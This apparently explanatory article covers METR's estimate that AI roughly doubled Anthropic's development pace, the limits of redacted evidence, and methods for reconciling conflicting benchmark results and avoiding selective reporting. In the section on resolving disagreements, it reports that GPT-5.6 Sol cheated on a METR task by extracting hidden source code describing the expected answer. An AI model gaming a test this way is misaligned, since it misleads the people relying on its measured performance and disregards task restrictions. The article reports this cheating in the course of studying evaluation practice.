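| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

Inside access gave METR the scores of unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) identifies these scores as the reason METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that training runs for three of these models finished between July and October. Outsiders who looked only at public models could reasonably argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had hardly changed.

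METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, mostly by assisting researchers rather than doing research alone, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

It also let METR compare what Anthropic had published with what it knew. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

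The September and November findings conflict less than they seem to. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's extra contribution would be about 1.18 times the old one, so AI multiplies it by about 1.6. On this reading, development could be almost twice as fast without AI alone having doubled the pace. At the top of the interval, 2.8, the same calculation gives an AI multiplier of just over 2. METR also considers its interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace, so it remains unclear whether AI alone has done so.

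### What still came from benchmarks

METR spent eleven weeks inside the company, but its evaluation still has the weaknesses of benchmarks. Its headline figure is a ratio of two slopes on a combined index, so it depends on the assumption that equal steps on that index represent equal progress. The index also consists largely of tasks that are easy to check, and METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", which exclude choosing a good research question.

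The earlier period matters as much as the recent one. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. If the normal rate was 20% higher than the measured one, the 1.9 falls to about 1.6. The lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers' models raises a similar doubt. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

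METR also had to rely on Anthropic for much of the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models.

Evidence from people was even harder to use than evidence from benchmarks. In informal Slack polls, staff with access to the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's.

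### Trusting METR's judgement

Readers can examine only part of the case for METR's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material.

Much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. Readers therefore have to trust that METR is honest and that it interpreted ambiguous evidence well, without seeing the evidence. METR thinks the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

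That judgement deserves some weight. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although it accepts free access and tokens, and it published criticism of Anthropic's risk report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who has access to the hidden evidence, says many of METR's conclusions match his own, but his agreement is less useful than an independent check because he works for the company.

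*Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That may justify the redactions, but it doesn't strengthen the public evidence.

An outsider can be fairly confident that Anthropic has been improving its models faster since October 2025, because even the lowest estimate among METR's alternative analyses shows some acceleration. A reasonable best estimate is that the pace has about doubled, but an outsider should have little confidence in that figure, and even less in the 80% that METR attributes to AI.

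Later assessments may be easier to check. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees in October received access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk staff. This separate arrangement lets them publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories, such as customer data and some details of model architecture.

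### Working through a disagreement

When two results conflict, the easiest thing to check is whether the testers used the same setup. Astra scored 59.6% on Terminal-Bench in one of Artificial Analysis's indexes and 56% in Codex, so a rival's 58% could look better or worse depending on which score it was compared with. Scoring rules are also worth checking. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it scored the model's cheating, which in one task involved extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. The higher figure counts cheating as success, so it is of little use to a buyer who wants an agent to respect restrictions.

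If the conditions match, the tests may be measuring different things, so both results can be right. On AA-Briefcase, a set of long business projects, Artificial Analysis found that Astra's analysis was better than GPT-5.6 Sol's but its presentation was worse. Averaging the two scores would hide the difference that a consultancy most needs to know about. Astra also scored lower than Sol on GDPval-AA, but that may simply be because it stopped too early. It took 24 turns per task, compared with Sol's 45. A tester could check this by asking Astra to keep working.

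Sometimes both tests bear on the same claim and still disagree. The usual statistical method is to weight each result by its precision, but this is right only if both tests estimate the same quantity. A better weight is

*w* = 1 / (*s*² + *t*²)

where *s* is the standard error of the measured gap between the models, and *t* is how far the gap on that test typically is from the gap in the real work. The combined estimate is the weighted average of the gaps.

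In an invented example, model A leads model B by 4 points on an automated benchmark with a standard error of 1, while B leads by 10 points in an expert review with a standard error of 5. If the tester weights the results by precision alone, the benchmark counts 25 times as much as the review, and A leads by about 3.5 points overall. But suppose past comparisons show that the benchmark is typically off by 10 points from the real gap between models, and the review by 3. Adding the squares of these errors to the squared standard errors changes the weights to 1/101 for the benchmark and 1/34 for the review. B then leads by about 6.5 points, with a margin of error of about 10.

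The result now favours B, though not conclusively. The method's weakness is that few testers know *t*. They can estimate it by running both kinds of test on several models, as a company does when it sends a weak model to expert review to check its screening. Without such data, they have to guess *t* and should try other plausible values. In this example, the models tie if the benchmark's typical miss is about 3.5 points instead of 10.

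Some disagreements have no correct resolution because each model is better at something. If one model does at least as well on every relevant test, it wins however the tests are weighted. Otherwise, the tester should report each model's score on each test and state the weighting at which the choice would change. For example, Opus 5.5 leads Astra by 8.3 points on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and trails by 5.9 on Terminal-Bench-Science. If a point on either test is worth the same to a laboratory (a strong assumption), it should prefer Astra once scientific tasks make up more than about 58% of the work. Most laboratories will know whether their share is above that, even if they can't give an exact figure.

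### Choosing the tests after seeing the scores

A serious objection to using many tests is that they make selective reporting easier. Suppose two companies have equally good models and run ten independent tests, each as likely to favour one as the other. The chance that a given company leads on at least three is about 95%, and the chance that both do is about 89%. Each could then publish an accurate table of three tests and claim to be ahead. Requiring statistical significance doesn't fully solve the problem, because with 20 such tests a company still has about a 40% chance of a "significant" lead on at least one.

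The launch claims for Astra and Opus 5.5 fit this pattern, but they don't prove that either company selected results that favored its model. Companies also leave out tests for innocent reasons, such as cost, and Anthropic reported two tests on which Astra was ahead. But readers can't tell whether a test was left out for an innocent reason or because the result was unfavorable.

Testers should fix the tests and their weights before seeing any scores. Using a single benchmark wouldn't remove the need for this, since a company could choose that after seeing the scores too. A written plan should cover the version of each test, the harness, the effort setting, the number of runs, how large a lead has to be to count, and how to handle missing scores. Testers should then report every result, including the unhelpful ones, and label any test they added later.

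A planned test may turn out to have faulty tasks, or both models may score near 100% on it. The tester can still drop it, as long as she explains why and shows the verdict with and without it. METR could not avoid such choices in its November assessment, but it published the range they produced, from 1.1 to 2.9, beside its preferred figure of 1.9.

People who rely on other people's tests can still decide what will count before they look up the scores. The software team might give FrontierCode a weight of 60% and Terminal-Bench 40%. Opus 5.5's weighted score is then 0.7 points higher than Astra's with Artificial Analysis's Terminal-Bench results, and 4.1 points higher with Anthropic's. If the team required a lead of at least three points to choose a model, its choice of source would decide the outcome. It could settle that choice before anyone knew which model it favoured by adopting a rule,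 such as using the independent run whenever there is one.
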